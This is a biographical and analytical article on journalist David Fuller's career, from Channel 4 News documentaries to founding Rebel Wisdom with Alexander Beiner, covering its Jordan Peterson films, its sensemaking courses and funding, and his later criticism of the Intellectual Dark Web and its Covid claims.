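# David Fuller: from Channel 4 News to Rebel Wisdom

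## From television news to the first Jordan Peterson films

David Fuller is a British journalist and documentary maker. After about a decade at Channel 4 News, a British evening news programme, he founded Rebel Wisdom, a media company that put films and long interviews on YouTube and ran events and courses. He ran it with the writer Alexander Beiner from about 2017 to 2022. Its first two documentaries were about Jordan Peterson, a clinical psychologist at the University of Toronto whose following was then growing very fast. Fuller later became a critic of Peterson.

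Peterson was one of the best-known members of the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of commentators who reached large audiences outside established media. The neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris was also a member. Eric Weinstein, an American mathematician and investor, named the group after the dark web, a barely regulated part of the internet with a reputation for illegal trade. Bari Weiss made the name widely known by profiling the members in the *New York Times*. Shortly afterwards, in May 2018, UnHerd, a British online magazine friendly to the group, called the name an over-dramatic metaphor. The magazine counted libertarians, liberals and left-wingers among the members, and their views of religion ranged from hostility to friendly interest. In its view, their common trait was that each had offended against political correctness.

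The broader term "alternative media" covers podcasts, video channels and newsletters that people run outside broadcasters and newspapers, usually with money from their audience. Much of that money comes through Patreon, a website where supporters pledge a regular sum to someone whose work they like. In *Outselling the Bible*, a March 2018 post on the *London Review of Books* blog, Earle put Peterson's Patreon income at over $60,000 a month. Rebel Wisdom asked its viewers for support in the same way from the start.

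### Channel 4 News and *Unreported World*

Most of the public information about Fuller's early career comes from biographies that he or his company wrote, and other people's records confirm only parts of it. Rebel Wisdom wrote on its early company page that he studied philosophy at university in Manchester and then worked for Channel 4 News for ten years as a reporter, producer and director. In an essay from early 2018, Fuller gave 2006 as his starting year and included More 4 News, an offshoot of the main programme, in his time there.

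It is less clear when he left. In the 2018 essay, Fuller wrote that he "worked at Channel 4 News" for ten years, which would run from 2006 to 2016, but also that he had worked there "since 2006", as if he still did. Rebel Wisdom, introducing the film that the essay accompanied, wrote that he "used to work" there and gave the length of time as "over a decade". Freelance work would explain the inconsistency, though neither text mentions any.

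According to his company's biography of him, Fuller was in 2008 the first mainstream television journalist to cover the renaissance of psychedelic science, the return of serious research on drugs such as LSD and psilocybin after decades of very little. He may well have been early, but the claim that he was first is his own. The Unspeakable, a podcast that had him as a guest, printed it in nearly the same words as his company, and HowTheLightGetsIn, a British festival of philosophy and music, shortened it to a line about "scooping" the story, but neither offers separate evidence.

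According to the same company account, from 2011 he made documentaries for the BBC and Channel 4, mainly for *Unreported World*, Channel 4's foreign affairs series. The biography calls the series Emmy-winning, and Channel 4 does list a 2012 News and Documentary Emmy for coverage of a breaking story. The award went to the series, and nothing connects it to any of Fuller's films.

Fuller's documentary *The Invisible People* is a 25-minute episode of *Unreported World*, broadcast on Channel 4 on 10 October 2014. TheTVDB's *The Invisible People* (2014), an entry in an online television database, lists Fuller as producer and Giles Duley as reporter. Duley is a photographer who lost both legs and an arm to a landmine in Afghanistan. The two went to Lebanon to film disabled refugees from the war in Syria, many of them children. They spoke to the refugees, their families and the organisations trying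 to help them as the Lebanese government struggled to cope.

The broadcaster's publicity confirms the film but not Fuller's part in it. Channel 4's *Unreported World* (2014), the press release for that year's series, presents the episode as Duley's and names Quicksilver Media, an independent firm, as the production company. The RSA (2014), a London society that holds public talks, announced a preview under the working title *Syria's Invisible Refugees*, with Duley on a panel with speakers from Handicap International and the UN refugee agency. It gave the same broadcast date, so the date is well supported. Fuller's producer credit rests on the database entry and his own biographies. There is no reason to doubt it, since press releases for this kind of series promote the reporter and don't mention producers.

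Fuller's biography also states that *The Invisible People* was shortlisted for the Royal Television Society awards in 2015, and the society's records confirm this. *RTS Television Journalism Awards 2015* (2015) lists the film as a losing nominee for The Independent Award, presented on 18 February. The winner was *Bruce Lee, King of the Sewers*, a Channel 4 News report about people living in the sewers of Bucharest. TV Newsroom, which published the full list of nominations before the ceremony, credits *The Invisible People* to Quicksilver Media for Channel 4, so the nomination was for the film and its makers.

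### *Truth in the Time of Chaos*

In June 2017, Fuller published a blog post about Peterson, "Insisting on the Truth in Times of Chaos", and that October he went to Toronto to film an interview with him. Peterson had become famous over the previous year for opposing a Canadian bill on gender identity, under which he believed the state would compel people to use particular pronouns. Many people who discovered him through the controversy went on to watch his lectures, which dealt more with religion, suffering and personal responsibility than with legislation.

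That second audience is the film's starting point. RMDB's film-database entry, *Jordan Peterson*, credits Fuller as director and describes viewers who had found Peterson through his attacks on political correctness and now thought him one of the world's most significant thinkers. The film runs fifty minutes, and its billed cast is only Peterson and Fuller.

Fuller recalled that his first question in Toronto was whether Peterson was ready for his rise to continue. Much of the rest of the interview concerned two ideas from the Swiss psychologist Carl Jung: the "shadow", meaning whatever people repress or deny about themselves, and "synchronicity", meaning coincidences that have no causal link but seem to belong together. The two men discussed whether events start to "line up" for people who have faced the shadow and become "aligned" with themselves, as Fuller put it. Fuller already believed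 that Peterson's message suited the times and that Peterson would soon be much better known, and the interview was not adversarial. He wrote about the film as an admirer who wanted to explain Peterson to people who knew only the controversy.

RMDB dates the first film's release to 4 January 2018. This roughly matches Fuller's essay, which appeared with his second Peterson film in mid-February and put the first "just over a month" earlier. He called the earlier film the first full documentary about Peterson, adding at one point "as far as I know"; his company repeated the claim without that qualification. In notes to a conversation with Fuller in London in July 2018, which VoiceRank reproduces, Peterson wrote that Rebel Wisdom had produced two documentaries about his ideas.

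### The Newman interview and *A Glitch in the Matrix*

Twelve days after that release date, on 16 January 2018, Channel 4 News posted a thirty-minute interview by Cathy Newman, one of its presenters, with Peterson, who was promoting his book *12 Rules for Life*. Newman pressed him on pronouns, his followers' conduct online and the gender pay gap, which he denied was a result of discrimination. The exchange that spread widely began when she asked why his right to free speech should outweigh a trans person's right not to be offended. According to Walker's *Channel 4 News hire ‘security specialists’ after presenter Cathy Newman threatened*, in the trade paper *Press Gazette*, Peterson answered that thinking requires risking offence, and that Newman was taking that risk with him, as a good interviewer should. She struggled for a reply and then conceded, "You have got me."

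The interview had 1.5 million views within days and about eight million by March. It also brought Peterson many more followers. Earle counted 35,000 new followers across Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in the fifteen days before the interview and 253,000 in the fifteen days after.

Some of the criticism of Newman was about how she conducted the interview. Conor Friedersdorf of *The Atlantic*, quoted in FEE's *As a Video Editor, This Interview Reel Appalled Me* (2018), objected to a pattern in which one person restates what another has said so that it sounds more offensive, hostile or absurd than it was. Newman seemed untroubled at first. In a tweet of 17 January, reproduced in Newstalk 1010's *British TV station hires extra security after interview with Canadian prof*, she wrote that she had "thoroughly enjoyed" the interview.

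But much of the response was abuse, and some of it was criminal. Within the week Ben de Pear, the programme's editor, said that the scale of the threats to Newman had forced Channel 4 News to bring in security specialists. *British journalist subject to online threats following interview with Jordan Peterson* (2018), a report in The Varsity, the student newspaper at Peterson's university, described the abuse as gender-based. Newman gave her account that December in Prospect's *In 2019 we can defeat the online trolls* (2018). People sent her sexual insults and specific threats to come and execute her. Someone published her home address, and others vandalised her Wikipedia page. The security experts thought some of the accounts were bots. The police could do nothing, she wrote, because so many of the threats came from accounts in the United States and Canada.

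On 19 January Peterson told his Twitter followers, "If you're threatening her, stop." But he later told the *Radio Times*, as the Press and Journal reported, that a call to the police was not evidence of a credible threat and that he had been appalled to see Channel 4 build a "victim narrative".

Fuller tried to mediate. He wrote in the essay that he wanted to put Peterson and Newman in touch privately, so that she could explain what was really happening at her end and they could talk away from the public. He also thought that the programme should invite Peterson back for a second interview and a proper exchange of ideas. Peterson was keen on the private conversation, he wrote, and "Cathy and Channel 4 News were not." This account rests on Fuller's word alone, and he declined to reveal the messages. He acknowledged that a news organisation hates to become the story, but he hardly touched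 on the more obvious reason for a refusal, that Newman was receiving death threats from people who presented themselves as Peterson's supporters. He went little further than writing that she and her colleagues "felt under attack" and mentioning "a level of animosity", although de Pear had made the threats public a month earlier.

*A Glitch in the Matrix* came out of this failed mediation. Its MVDB entry gives a date of 17 February 2018 and a running time of one hour. Fuller appears on screen, and the new contributors include Jordan Greenhall, a writer on technology and society. There is also archive footage of the podcaster Joe Rogan, the online interviewer Dave Rubin and Newman. Fuller said he risked being accused of disloyalty. He still had friends at Channel 4 News, and he wrote the essay partly to explain himself to them.

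Fuller argued that broadcasters see the world through ideological filters that they do not notice. In the United States, he said, commercial pressure causes the distortion. Britain guards against that with a BBC at arm's length from government and a regulator, Ofcom, that can rule on bias, but he thought its broadcasting was distorted by a "liberal groupthink", which was subtler than commercial pressure and, he hoped, easier to change. In his view, these filters had kept journalists from foreseeing the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump. He thought the Newman interview made them visible to everyone, because Newman kept responding to a position that Peterson did not hold. Drawing on Jung, he argued that liberals who think of themselves as tolerant disown their own anger and judgement, which then come out in how they treat opponents. He also argued that serious discussion was moving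 to the long interviews of Rogan, Rubin and Harris, and that a broadcaster that could not adapt would lose the people who form opinion.

Peterson's own work gave Fuller a reason to think this mattered beyond television. Peterson holds that political leanings depend heavily on temperament. Liberals tend to score high on openness, a trait that goes with interest in ideas and art, and conservatives on conscientiousness, which goes with duty and order. Each side is good at things the other is bad at, so a democracy needs them to keep talking. Fuller saw the interview as an example of that conversation breaking down, and thought the consequences of not repairing it "could be fatal".

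The claim that Newman misread Peterson has decent backing, since Friedersdorf reached it independently. But Friedersdorf described such misreading as a general trend in modern communication, and the FEE article found it on social media as well as on cable news. If so, it does little to distinguish old media from new. Fuller cited the viewing figures as a sign of a cultural watershed, but they do not show why people watched. Millions could have watched because the clip exposed a blind spot in British journalism, or because they enjoy seeing a presenter lost for words. The abuse of Newman also came from the online world that Fuller was presenting as the better place to talk. That does not refute his criticism of broadcasters, but it should have made him slower to assume that the alternative would do better.

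When Fuller uploaded footage of the Channel 4 interview, the system immediately flagged it as a copyright violation, but his clips from Rubin and Rogan went through. He attributed this to the podcasters' mindset of "abundance" and the broadcaster's mindset of "scarcity". A simpler explanation is that podcasters gain supporters when their clips circulate freely, while broadcasters have footage to license and rights to protect. Either explanation helps account for why online shows were spreading so fast.

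### When and why Rebel Wisdom began

Accounts of when the company started differ by a year. Second Renaissance's *Rebel Wisdom*, a directory entry, dates it to 2017. The Unspeakable dates it to 2018 and calls the Peterson interview the company's first production. Erik Haines writes in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Rebel Wisdom* that Fuller and Beiner founded the company in late 2017 and launched it in 2018. His version fits the rest of the evidence best, because Fuller recorded the interview in October 2017 and the film came out the following January.

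Fuller's motives for founding Rebel Wisdom are less clear. According to the HowTheLightGetsIn biography, he was inspired by filming disabled refugees in Lebanon. That is a surprising origin for a channel about psychology and ideas, and the claim may come from a hasty reading of the company's early biography. That text mentions his Lebanon film, *The Invisible People*, immediately before saying that "this experience", together with his interest in philosophy, led to Rebel Wisdom. In context, "this experience" seems to mean his documentary work as a whole, but someone shortening the text could easily take it to mean the Lebanon film. Three years also separate that film from the Toronto interview.

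Peterson is the better-documented influence. The notes to an episode of the podcast *Emerge*, in Mofibo's *David Fuller*, list him first and then "the inspiration (and synchronicities)" behind the founding. This presumably refers to a coincidence Fuller described in his essay: after he made a film about Peterson, Peterson gave his viral interview on the programme where Fuller used to work. Haines gives a more general motive, that established journalism could not handle the cultural and philosophical questions that 2016 had made urgent. *A Glitch in the Matrix* makes a similar argument. The two motives are compatible, since Peterson was Fuller's main example of what broadcasters were missing.

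Both Peterson films were out by May 2018, when Weiss's profile of the Intellectual Dark Web appeared in the *New York Times*. The BBC's account implies that the article came first. Lewis (2022) gave Fuller an episode of *New Gurus*, a Radio 4 series about online teachers and their followers. Its published summary opens with the article that "anointed" the group in 2018, then describes Fuller as someone who found the group intoxicating enough to leave mainstream media and start a YouTube channel.

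The summary is more accurate if it refers to the group rather than the article. The phrase was in circulation before Weiss used it. Fuller's February essay had a section on the Intellectual Dark Web, in which he credited the name to Rubin and then quoted Rubin crediting it to Weinstein "a few months ago". Even so, Fuller seems to have started with Peterson rather than the group, since he was writing about Peterson in June 2017, probably before Weinstein had coined the term.

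Accounts differ on whether Fuller left television by choice. Lewis's summary and Haines both say he did, but UnHerd (2022), introducing an interview with him, reported that his employers at Channel 4 froze him out for making a documentary about Peterson. Both could be true if Channel 4 stopped giving him work when he already meant to leave. UnHerd gave no details and included no reply from Channel 4, and its source was most likely Fuller himself. UnHerd's account does fit with what he wrote in February 2018, when he expected his former colleagues to take the second film badly and released it anyway.

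## How Rebel Wisdom worked: films, retreats and courses

Fuller handled Rebel Wisdom's films and interviews, and Beiner handled its live events and courses. Beiner's background was in meditation and events rather than journalism. According to Rebel Wisdom, he co-founded a meditation school, Open Meditation, in 2012, developed live experiences for events and marketing agencies, and helped to organise Breaking Convention, a large European conference on psychedelic science and culture. Fuller shared his interest in psychedelics and had covered the research for television.

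The division was loose, since both men led the men's retreats and hosted the main course. It is also unclear whether they began as equals. On one version of its company page, Rebel Wisdom credited Fuller alone with founding the business, and called him "Founder" and Beiner "Co-Founder". On a later version, which mentions a book Beiner was to publish in June 2023, Rebel Wisdom credited both men and called each "Founder".

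The register of British companies fits the earlier wording better. Companies House's *REBEL WISDOM LIMITED* lists Fuller as a controlling person from 8 March 2018, with at least three quarters of the voting rights, and Beiner only from 1 March 2019. Both men became directors of a second company, evidently meant for the teaching side, on 19 February 2019, according to Companies House's *REBEL WISDOM TRAININGS LIMITED*. Beiner may well have helped to start the venture, but on paper it was Fuller's for the first year. Second Renaissance also lists Ivo Mensch among Rebel Wisdom's people, without giving a role.

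### The men's weekends and the first Summit

The work with men may be older than the films. Wild Culture's *A Male Response to #MeToo*, a conversation between two of the founders, introduces Rebel Wisdom as "a group of men in the UK" who had been looking at masculinity since well before the movement against sexual harassment took off. The movement took off in October 2017, the month Fuller filmed Peterson in Toronto. One of the founders said that most of the work men need to do on themselves is about "getting grounded in their masculinity".

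The "New Masculinity" weekends turned this into a residential workshop that ran from Friday evening to Sunday afternoon, with food and a bed included in the price. Rebel Wisdom's *‘New Masculinity’ Weekend Retreats* promised a programme made up entirely of exercises. The men practised "inquiry", which the company described as a talking meditation. They also shared their experiences in groups, did active meditations and tried techniques for reaching "flow", a state of complete absorption. Fuller and Beiner led the weekends themselves. Rafia Morgan, an experienced facilitator, had mentored them.

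Much of this was close to Peterson's ideas. The weekends were supposed to introduce each man to his "shadow", the Jungian idea that Fuller and Peterson had discussed in Toronto, so that he could use it as "fuel". The men were meant to go home readier to tell the truth and take responsibility for their lives, which is roughly what Peterson was telling his readers to do. Fuller and Beiner thought people needed to experience such ideas, not just watch a film about them.

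The company also assured men that it put forward no concept of masculinity for them to accept or reject. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the advertisement, in which it promised contact with "your own masculine essence" and described the result as a relaxed confidence "in service to the world". This assumed that men have such an essence, which some men might have doubted. The company printed one participant's thanks for "the beginning of a new epoch in my life as a man". He was clearly moved, but we can't tell from a letter the organisers chose how typical he was or whether the effect lasted.

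The first Rebel Wisdom Summit, held before the autumn of 2019, combined the retreat exercises with guests from the films. The speakers were the evolutionary biologists Bret Weinstein and Heather Heying (both members of the Intellectual Dark Web), the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, and Jordan Greenhall, who had appeared in *A Glitch in the Matrix*. After each talk, the audience discussed it in small groups, each with a facilitator. Rebel Wisdom limited the event to 150 people to keep it intimate, and tickets sold out within a few weeks.

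The organisers hoped that the groups would enter flow together, so that people would stop trying to win arguments and start to notice new ideas. They called flow a "specific neurological state", which made the method sound more scientific than it was. A small group with a good facilitator may well argue less and listen more, but we don't need a special brain state to explain that.

### The *War on Sensemaking* films

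"Sensemaking" became Rebel Wisdom's main theme, but the company did not coin the word. In 2021 the blogger behind drossbucket, who kept seeing it online, spent an hour trying to find out where it came from. The search first led to Karl Weick, an American organisational theorist who introduced the term to his field in the 1970s. Weick studied how people in organisations arrive at a workable story about what is happening to them, often during a crisis. One of his cases was the Mann Gulch fire, which killed thirteen firefighters after the wind drove it towards them. The blogger then found Rebel Wisdom's films, but no link between them and Weick.

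Weick and Rebel Wisdom used the word "sensemaking" quite differently. Weick was describing something people do all the time, and a summary of his theory that the blogger quotes includes the principle "plausibility over accuracy", meaning that people settle for a story that is good enough to act on. Rebel Wisdom used the word for something people do badly and could learn to do better. *The State of Sensemaking*, the company's announcement of a free online event in 2021, asked how people can tell truth from fiction online and argued that a society can't solve its problems without some shared sense of reality. It also insisted that sensemaking is a continuing process that people carry out together.

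Rebel Wisdom's channel became associated with the word "sensemaking" through a long filmed interview with Daniel Schmachtenberger, whom the company introduced as an "evolutionary philosopher" interested in how to design civilisations. The interview was published on YouTube on 19 August 2019, according to the notes to the audio version, Rebel Wisdom's *The War on Sensemaking* (2019).

In Rebel Wisdom's *War on Sensemaking*, Schmachtenberger discusses the "information ecology", his term for the information people get from news, governments, advertisers, social media and friends and use to make decisions. He thinks it is broken because people can no longer assume that most of what reaches them is accurate. Information can be untruthful, meaning the speaker doesn't believe it; untrue, meaning it doesn't match reality; or unrepresentative, meaning it doesn't give a fair picture of the whole. For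 example, a drug company can patent a synthetic molecule but not a natural one, so the money for trials goes to synthetic drugs. Even if every trial were honest and correct, someone comparing the evidence for drugs and herbs would get a distorted picture.

Schmachtenberger blames incentives for most of this. A speaker whose interests differ from the listener's has a reason to bluff or hold something back. A company that makes a breakthrough in cancer research keeps it from other researchers in order to patent the result. Intelligence agencies on the same side hide things from each other because they compete for the same budget. He compares all this to pollution, since each person gains a little from a distortion that harms everyone else.

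His other explanation is that ideas win by being good at spreading, whether or not they are true. Some also come with what he calls protector memes, beliefs that stop people from examining the main belief. His example is the teaching that doubt comes from the devil. He thinks secular groups do something similar when they dismiss anyone who disagrees as a conspiracy theorist or a pseudo-scientist.

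Social media companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose whatever will keep each user scrolling, and Schmachtenberger likens the user's position to playing chess against a machine that can beat Garry Kasparov. He also says people disagree fiercely about the dangers of AI, gene editing and climate change while developers press on at full speed.

As a remedy, he suggests that people train their attention as they would a muscle and ask why someone is sending a given message. He also suggests that they form small groups whose members commit to being honest with one another and withholding nothing.

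The distinction between true and representative is useful well beyond medicine. But the film is much better at giving reasons for distrust than at helping viewers decide whom to trust. Schmachtenberger compares people who accept climate science because the UN or a foundation endorses it with religious fundamentalists, since neither group has looked at the data. Almost nobody can check the data on most questions, but a belief held on trust can still be well founded if the people behind it have good ways of catching their own errors, and scientists generally have better ones than preachers do. A viewer who concluded that all borrowed beliefs are equally unreliable would be worse at sensemaking than before. Schmachtenberger was also careless with evidence himself. He claimed, without naming a study, that about half the articles in leading medical journals turn out within five years to be mostly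 inaccurate.

In Rebel Wisdom's *War on Sensemaking II*, he said he had read the comments on the first film and followed discussions of it elsewhere. Some viewers had learned that news can be propaganda and concluded that the other side's news was the propaganda. They were using his ideas "in ways that further broke" what he wanted to repair. The sequel is about how people can turn any idea, even a true one, into a weapon. He advised viewers on the left to follow the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, until they understood why others found them convincing. He advised viewers on the right to read Foucault and Derrida before dismissing postmodernism. This advice is more practical than most of the first film, and he deserves credit for responding to how people were using it.

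Rebel Wisdom reported that the first film had over 125,000 views in a month. That is far fewer than the eight million for Newman's interview with Peterson, but a lot for a film that consists almost entirely of one man explaining why people mislead each other. A list published with Rebel Wisdom's *The War on Sensemaking V* includes five films in the series, four of them with Schmachtenberger. The third and fourth are both from 2020. The third features Jamie Wheal, a writer on flow, and the fourth deals with the pandemic and conspiracy theories. In the fifth, Schmachtenberger introduced his own venture, the Consilience Project, as a way to fix the problem he had been describing.

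The films gave Rebel Wisdom a subject, sensemaking, that did not depend on Peterson. Its first documentaries had set out to explain him and what the press got wrong about him. After 2019 the company used "sensemaking" in the names of events, its main course and a membership tier. But the change was gradual. Greenhall was already talking about collective intelligence on the channel, and Schmachtenberger remarked in the first film that many earlier guests had been working on the same question. Schmachtenberger's interview probably gave an existing theme a name and a large audience.

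*A Glitch in the Matrix* was an edited documentary with a companion essay. In the first Schmachtenberger film, Fuller is hardly heard and the guest talks at length. Schmachtenberger defended the long format on camera, warning Fuller that anyone in media would come under pressure to cut things into five-minute pieces, and that nobody learns to think well from those. Rebel Wisdom also released audio versions as podcasts, so people could listen for an hour or more while doing something else.

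*the sense making web*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the sensemaking scene with the rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning that writes mostly in long posts. It credits the sensemakers with better use of recorded conversation and a better grasp of narrative and spirituality. But in a recorded conversation, a fluent talker can make a dozen factual claims in a few minutes, and few listeners will stop to look any of them up.

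### Online festivals and Sensemaking 101

The company had planned a second Summit over two days in the spring of 2020, and by late 2019 or early 2020 it was advertising a Rebel Wisdom Festival that May, with Schmachtenberger among the speakers. Then the pandemic made gatherings impossible. On 5 April, Rebel Wisdom held a free online day called *Resilience & Sensemaking*, with talks, breathwork, martial arts and yoga, which drew over 1,000 sign-ups. Three weeks later it held a second, *Clarity & Connection*, which also filled up, with more than 1,000 participants. Stephen Porges, a psychiatry professor known for a theory of how the nervous system responds to threat, gave a talk, and Tim Booth, the singer of the band James, led an ecstatic dance workshop. Rebel Wisdom asked those who could afford it to donate so it could pay facilitators who had lost their face-to-face work.

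The May festival probably went ahead online. The company was still advertising it as the next event when *Clarity & Connection* filled up in April, and Rebel Wisdom's *Become a member* offered supporters videos of "our big online festival in May". That page gives no year and also advertises a course from September 2021, so it could mean a later festival. Either way, moving online let the company reach several times as many people in a day as had attended the Summit.

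Sensemaking 101, the company's main course, took the same approach at greater length. It lasted eight weeks, according to the notes for Fuller's appearance on the podcast Other Life, and aimed to improve participants' judgement, thinking, speaking and relating to others. Fuller and Beiner hosted it, with guest teachers including Schmachtenberger and John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto.

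Rebel Wisdom described the course as moving "from the inside out". Students worked on mindfulness and discernment before turning to culture, systems and the media. The exercises probably resembled two that the company had developed for an online course and released free in April 2020. One was a guide to inquiry, the talking meditation from the men's weekends, and the other was a "sovereignty meditation". Schmachtenberger uses "sovereignty" to mean thinking for oneself instead of leaving it to an authority.

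Fuller gave a short version of the material in *Sensemaking 101*, a July 2022 episode of the podcast *Wild with Sarah Wilson*. He discussed how to argue with climate sceptics and why bullshitting is more dangerous than lying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the latter argument famous, reasoning that bullshitting is worse because a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, while a liar keeps track of it in order to hide it.

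Around the end of 2021, the company said the course had over 1,000 alumni, who rated it nine out of ten on average. Another run was due to start on 10 February 2022, and that July Wilson told listeners to look out for the next one. The rating shows that students enjoyed the course, but it would take some kind of test before and after to show whether they became better at telling truth from falsehood.

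Beiner also designed a more experimental course, *Hidden Ways of Knowing*, with an online weekend and four practice sessions. Nora Bateson, a systems theorist, taught "Warm Data", a method for seeing how information changes with its context. Tyson Yunkaporta, an Aboriginal academic, taught memory techniques, and Greg Thomas, a jazz musician, used the blues to talk about culture and race. Tune In To Leadership's *Rebel Wisdom Course* (2021), an instructor's announcement, calls the course "Sensemaking From the Edge" and gives its start date as 11 September 2021. Students could take part alone or with friends in someone's home. Beiner continued this kind of teaching after Rebel Wisdom ended, and What Is Emerging's *New Ways of Knowing* describes a later course of his as an extension of Sensemaking 101.

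### Who paid for it

The films were free to watch, so Rebel Wisdom raised money through Patreon, where supporters could join as a "Wise Rebel" for $5 a month or a "Sensemaker" for $25. The cheaper tier gave members exclusive films, recordings of events and a monthly call with Fuller and Beiner. Sensemakers could also question guests such as McGilchrist and Vervaeke in live sessions, some of which were later released on YouTube. They could also join the "Wisdom Gym", a series of practical classes led by well-known teachers, including Gabor Maté, a physician who writes on trauma, and Peter Levine, who developed a body-based therapy for it.

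The courses cost much more than membership. According to Rebel Wisdom, a place on *Hidden Ways of Knowing* was £395, or $550, though a group of four could share one booking for £900. Sensemakers got 15% off, a saving of $82.50. That was more than the price of three months' membership, so anyone planning to take the course had good reason to join first. Their discount on Sensemaking 101 was 25%. If a place on that course cost half as much as one on Beiner's, a thousand students would have brought in nearly £200,000 before discounts and teachers' fees. On that guess, courses could have mattered at least as much as Patreon.

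Rebel Wisdom used free material to lead people towards its paid material. It planned to release *The Sensemaking Companion*, a free introduction, on 5 January 2022, five weeks before the next run of Sensemaking 101. It also invited viewers to become members in the synopsis of the first Schmachtenberger film.

This was not improper, since independent journalists have to earn a living. But Schmachtenberger advised people to ask why anyone shares what they share, and Rebel Wisdom had a commercial interest in what it shared. Viewers who came to believe they could trust almost nobody were the most likely to buy a course on how to cope. Fuller had criticised American broadcasters for letting commercial pressure distort their work, and he now depended directly on an audience that could cancel at any time. He later worried about how that dependence affects commentators, a problem known as audience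 capture.

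## The break with the Intellectual Dark Web, the closure and later work

In early 2021 the *Sunday Times* published Peterson's first full interview after a serious illness and a long absence from public life, under the headline "A Broken Man". Peterson complained of the journalist's "sheer cruelty and spite". Fuller responded with a film in which he and Tim Lott, who had also been covering Peterson since 2017, discussed the ethics of the interview and the questions they would still like to ask Peterson. Rebel Wisdom described Peterson's treatment as an "ongoing trial by media", so Fuller's sympathies had not moved far since the Newman interview. But the company also called the outstanding questions "valid", whereas the first Peterson film had contained few hard questions.

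Fuller was already more critical of the group around Peterson. He had discussed its failings at length in *Currents 007*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show podcast published on 24 June 2020. The show's *Transcript of Currents 007* is rough and unrevised, but his argument is easy to follow.

He thought the Intellectual Dark Web had partly succeeded. It had got people discussing some subjects they had avoided, and its members trusted one another enough to explore new ideas, as when Peterson and Ben Shapiro talked about religious truth. Its warnings about campus politics also looked prescient to him that month, when younger journalists at American newspapers were rebelling against their editors.

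Some of the failures Fuller listed were bad luck. Pangburn, a company that staged large debates, cancelled events without refunding tickets, and then Peterson fell ill. Other failures were inherent to the group. The Intellectual Dark Web's members could hardly pass for outcasts after the *New York Times* had profiled them, especially as one of them, Joe Rogan, was arguably the most powerful broadcaster alive. They had also become a tribe while defining themselves as anti-tribal. When Sam Seder, a left-wing host, asked to debate Dave Rubin, the argument for refusing was that Seder was acting in bad faith. Fuller pointed out that almost anyone accused of bad faith would deny it, so the charge was a convenient way to keep critics out.

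Fuller was most critical of Rubin. He had used Rubin's interviews in *A Glitch in the Matrix* as an example of where serious discussion was going, but by 2020 he thought Rubin had narrowed his focus to criticising the left. Fuller said he had raised this with Rubin on Rubin's own show, and that Rubin was very unhappy about it.

Fuller's explanation drew on Ken Wilber, an American writer whose "integral theory" arranges worldviews in stages of development. In this theory, someone who sees what is wrong with postmodernism can either move on to a position that keeps its useful parts or fall back into simply attacking it. Fuller thought Peterson did the first at his best and the second at his worst. The scheme is hard to test, and whoever decides which positions are higher can rank their own near the top. But it let Fuller criticise Peterson and still stand by what he had admired in him.

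Fuller was too generous in counting the podcasts that Bret and Eric Weinstein had started among the Intellectual Dark Web's successes. Rutt said that the group's members were grounded in science and that he doubted any of them believed Covid was a Chinese hoax. Within fourteen months, Fuller was investigating claims about Covid vaccines made on Bret Weinstein's podcast.

### Audience capture

Fuller returned most often to the idea of audience capture, the process by which a commentator drifts towards saying what the audience rewards. On Rutt's podcast he gave the example of Shapiro, who he thought was so tied to the opinions conservative listeners wanted to hear that he probably could not change his mind on certain subjects. This can happen without anyone giving the commentator orders, because people who like a position subscribe and people who dislike it leave, which makes each change of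 mind harder than the last.

Fuller was very aware of the comments under Rebel Wisdom's films and said that he too had struggled to resist their pull. He said he could have released much more popular films, but that doing so would have destroyed the channel's community and reputation. This is plausible but can't be tested, because he didn't make those films. An audience that pays for nuance can also capture a journalist by rewarding him for looking independent, which is easier than being independent.

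He also described what he called algorithmic capture, a version that does not depend on any weakness in the commentator. If an algorithm keeps recommending a show to one kind of viewer, its hosts end up with that audience whatever they meant to say. Bret Weinstein and Heather Heying had noticed that platforms were grouping their podcast with right-wing material, although neither identified as right-wing.

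He returned to the pressures on creators in a film with Chris Williamson, whose podcast *Modern Wisdom* shared many guests with Rebel Wisdom. According to Rebel Wisdom, the two also discussed the ethics of hosting people from very different backgrounds, and the film included clips from a YouTube series about Rubin. Meghan Daum, the host of The Unspeakable, talked to Fuller about what happens when honest brokering threatens a commentator's "brand". When he appeared on her podcast in turn, The Unspeakable called him "somewhat disenchanted" with the Intellectual Dark Web and asked whether heterodoxy was becoming a "homodoxy", a new set of opinions that everyone in the group was expected to hold.

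### The Covid films

Fuller knew Weinstein and Heying, who had spoken at the first Rebel Wisdom Summit. In the summer of 2021 they were giving airtime on their *DarkHorse* podcast to claims that Covid vaccines were dangerous and that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, could prevent and treat the disease. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *Bret Weinstein, Would-Be Galileo* describes Weinstein as having become a "science contrarian and conspiracy theorist".

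Fuller began by presenting both sides. *Ivermectin, Yes or No* featured Tess Lawrie, one of the drug's most outspoken advocates, and two sceptics, Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, an Australian epidemiologist, and Graham Walker, an emergency doctor in San Francisco. Rebel Wisdom published a briefing document to go with it. On 4 August YouTube took the film down as "medical misinformation", then restored it on appeal. Rebel Wisdom complained that it had received no explanation. The complaint was fair, since a film featuring an advocate and two sceptics is close to what people should ideally watch before making up their minds.

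Fuller also interviewed people on several sides of the argument over *DarkHorse*. Yuri Deigin, a longevity entrepreneur, had appeared on the podcast in 2020 to argue that Covid might have come from a laboratory. He had since written a highly critical article about Bret Weinstein for the magazine *Quillette*, and told Fuller why he thought Weinstein was wrong. Eric Weinstein discussed the criticism of his brother and blamed deeper problems, including poor leadership during the pandemic.

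Another guest was Zubin Damania, an American doctor who broadcasts as ZDoggMD and whom some commenters had called a shill for the drug industry. Damania's list of topics shows that Fuller challenged him, asking about the dangers of letting drug companies steer the response to Covid and whether someone so scathing about "anti-vaxxers" was living up to his own talk of good faith.

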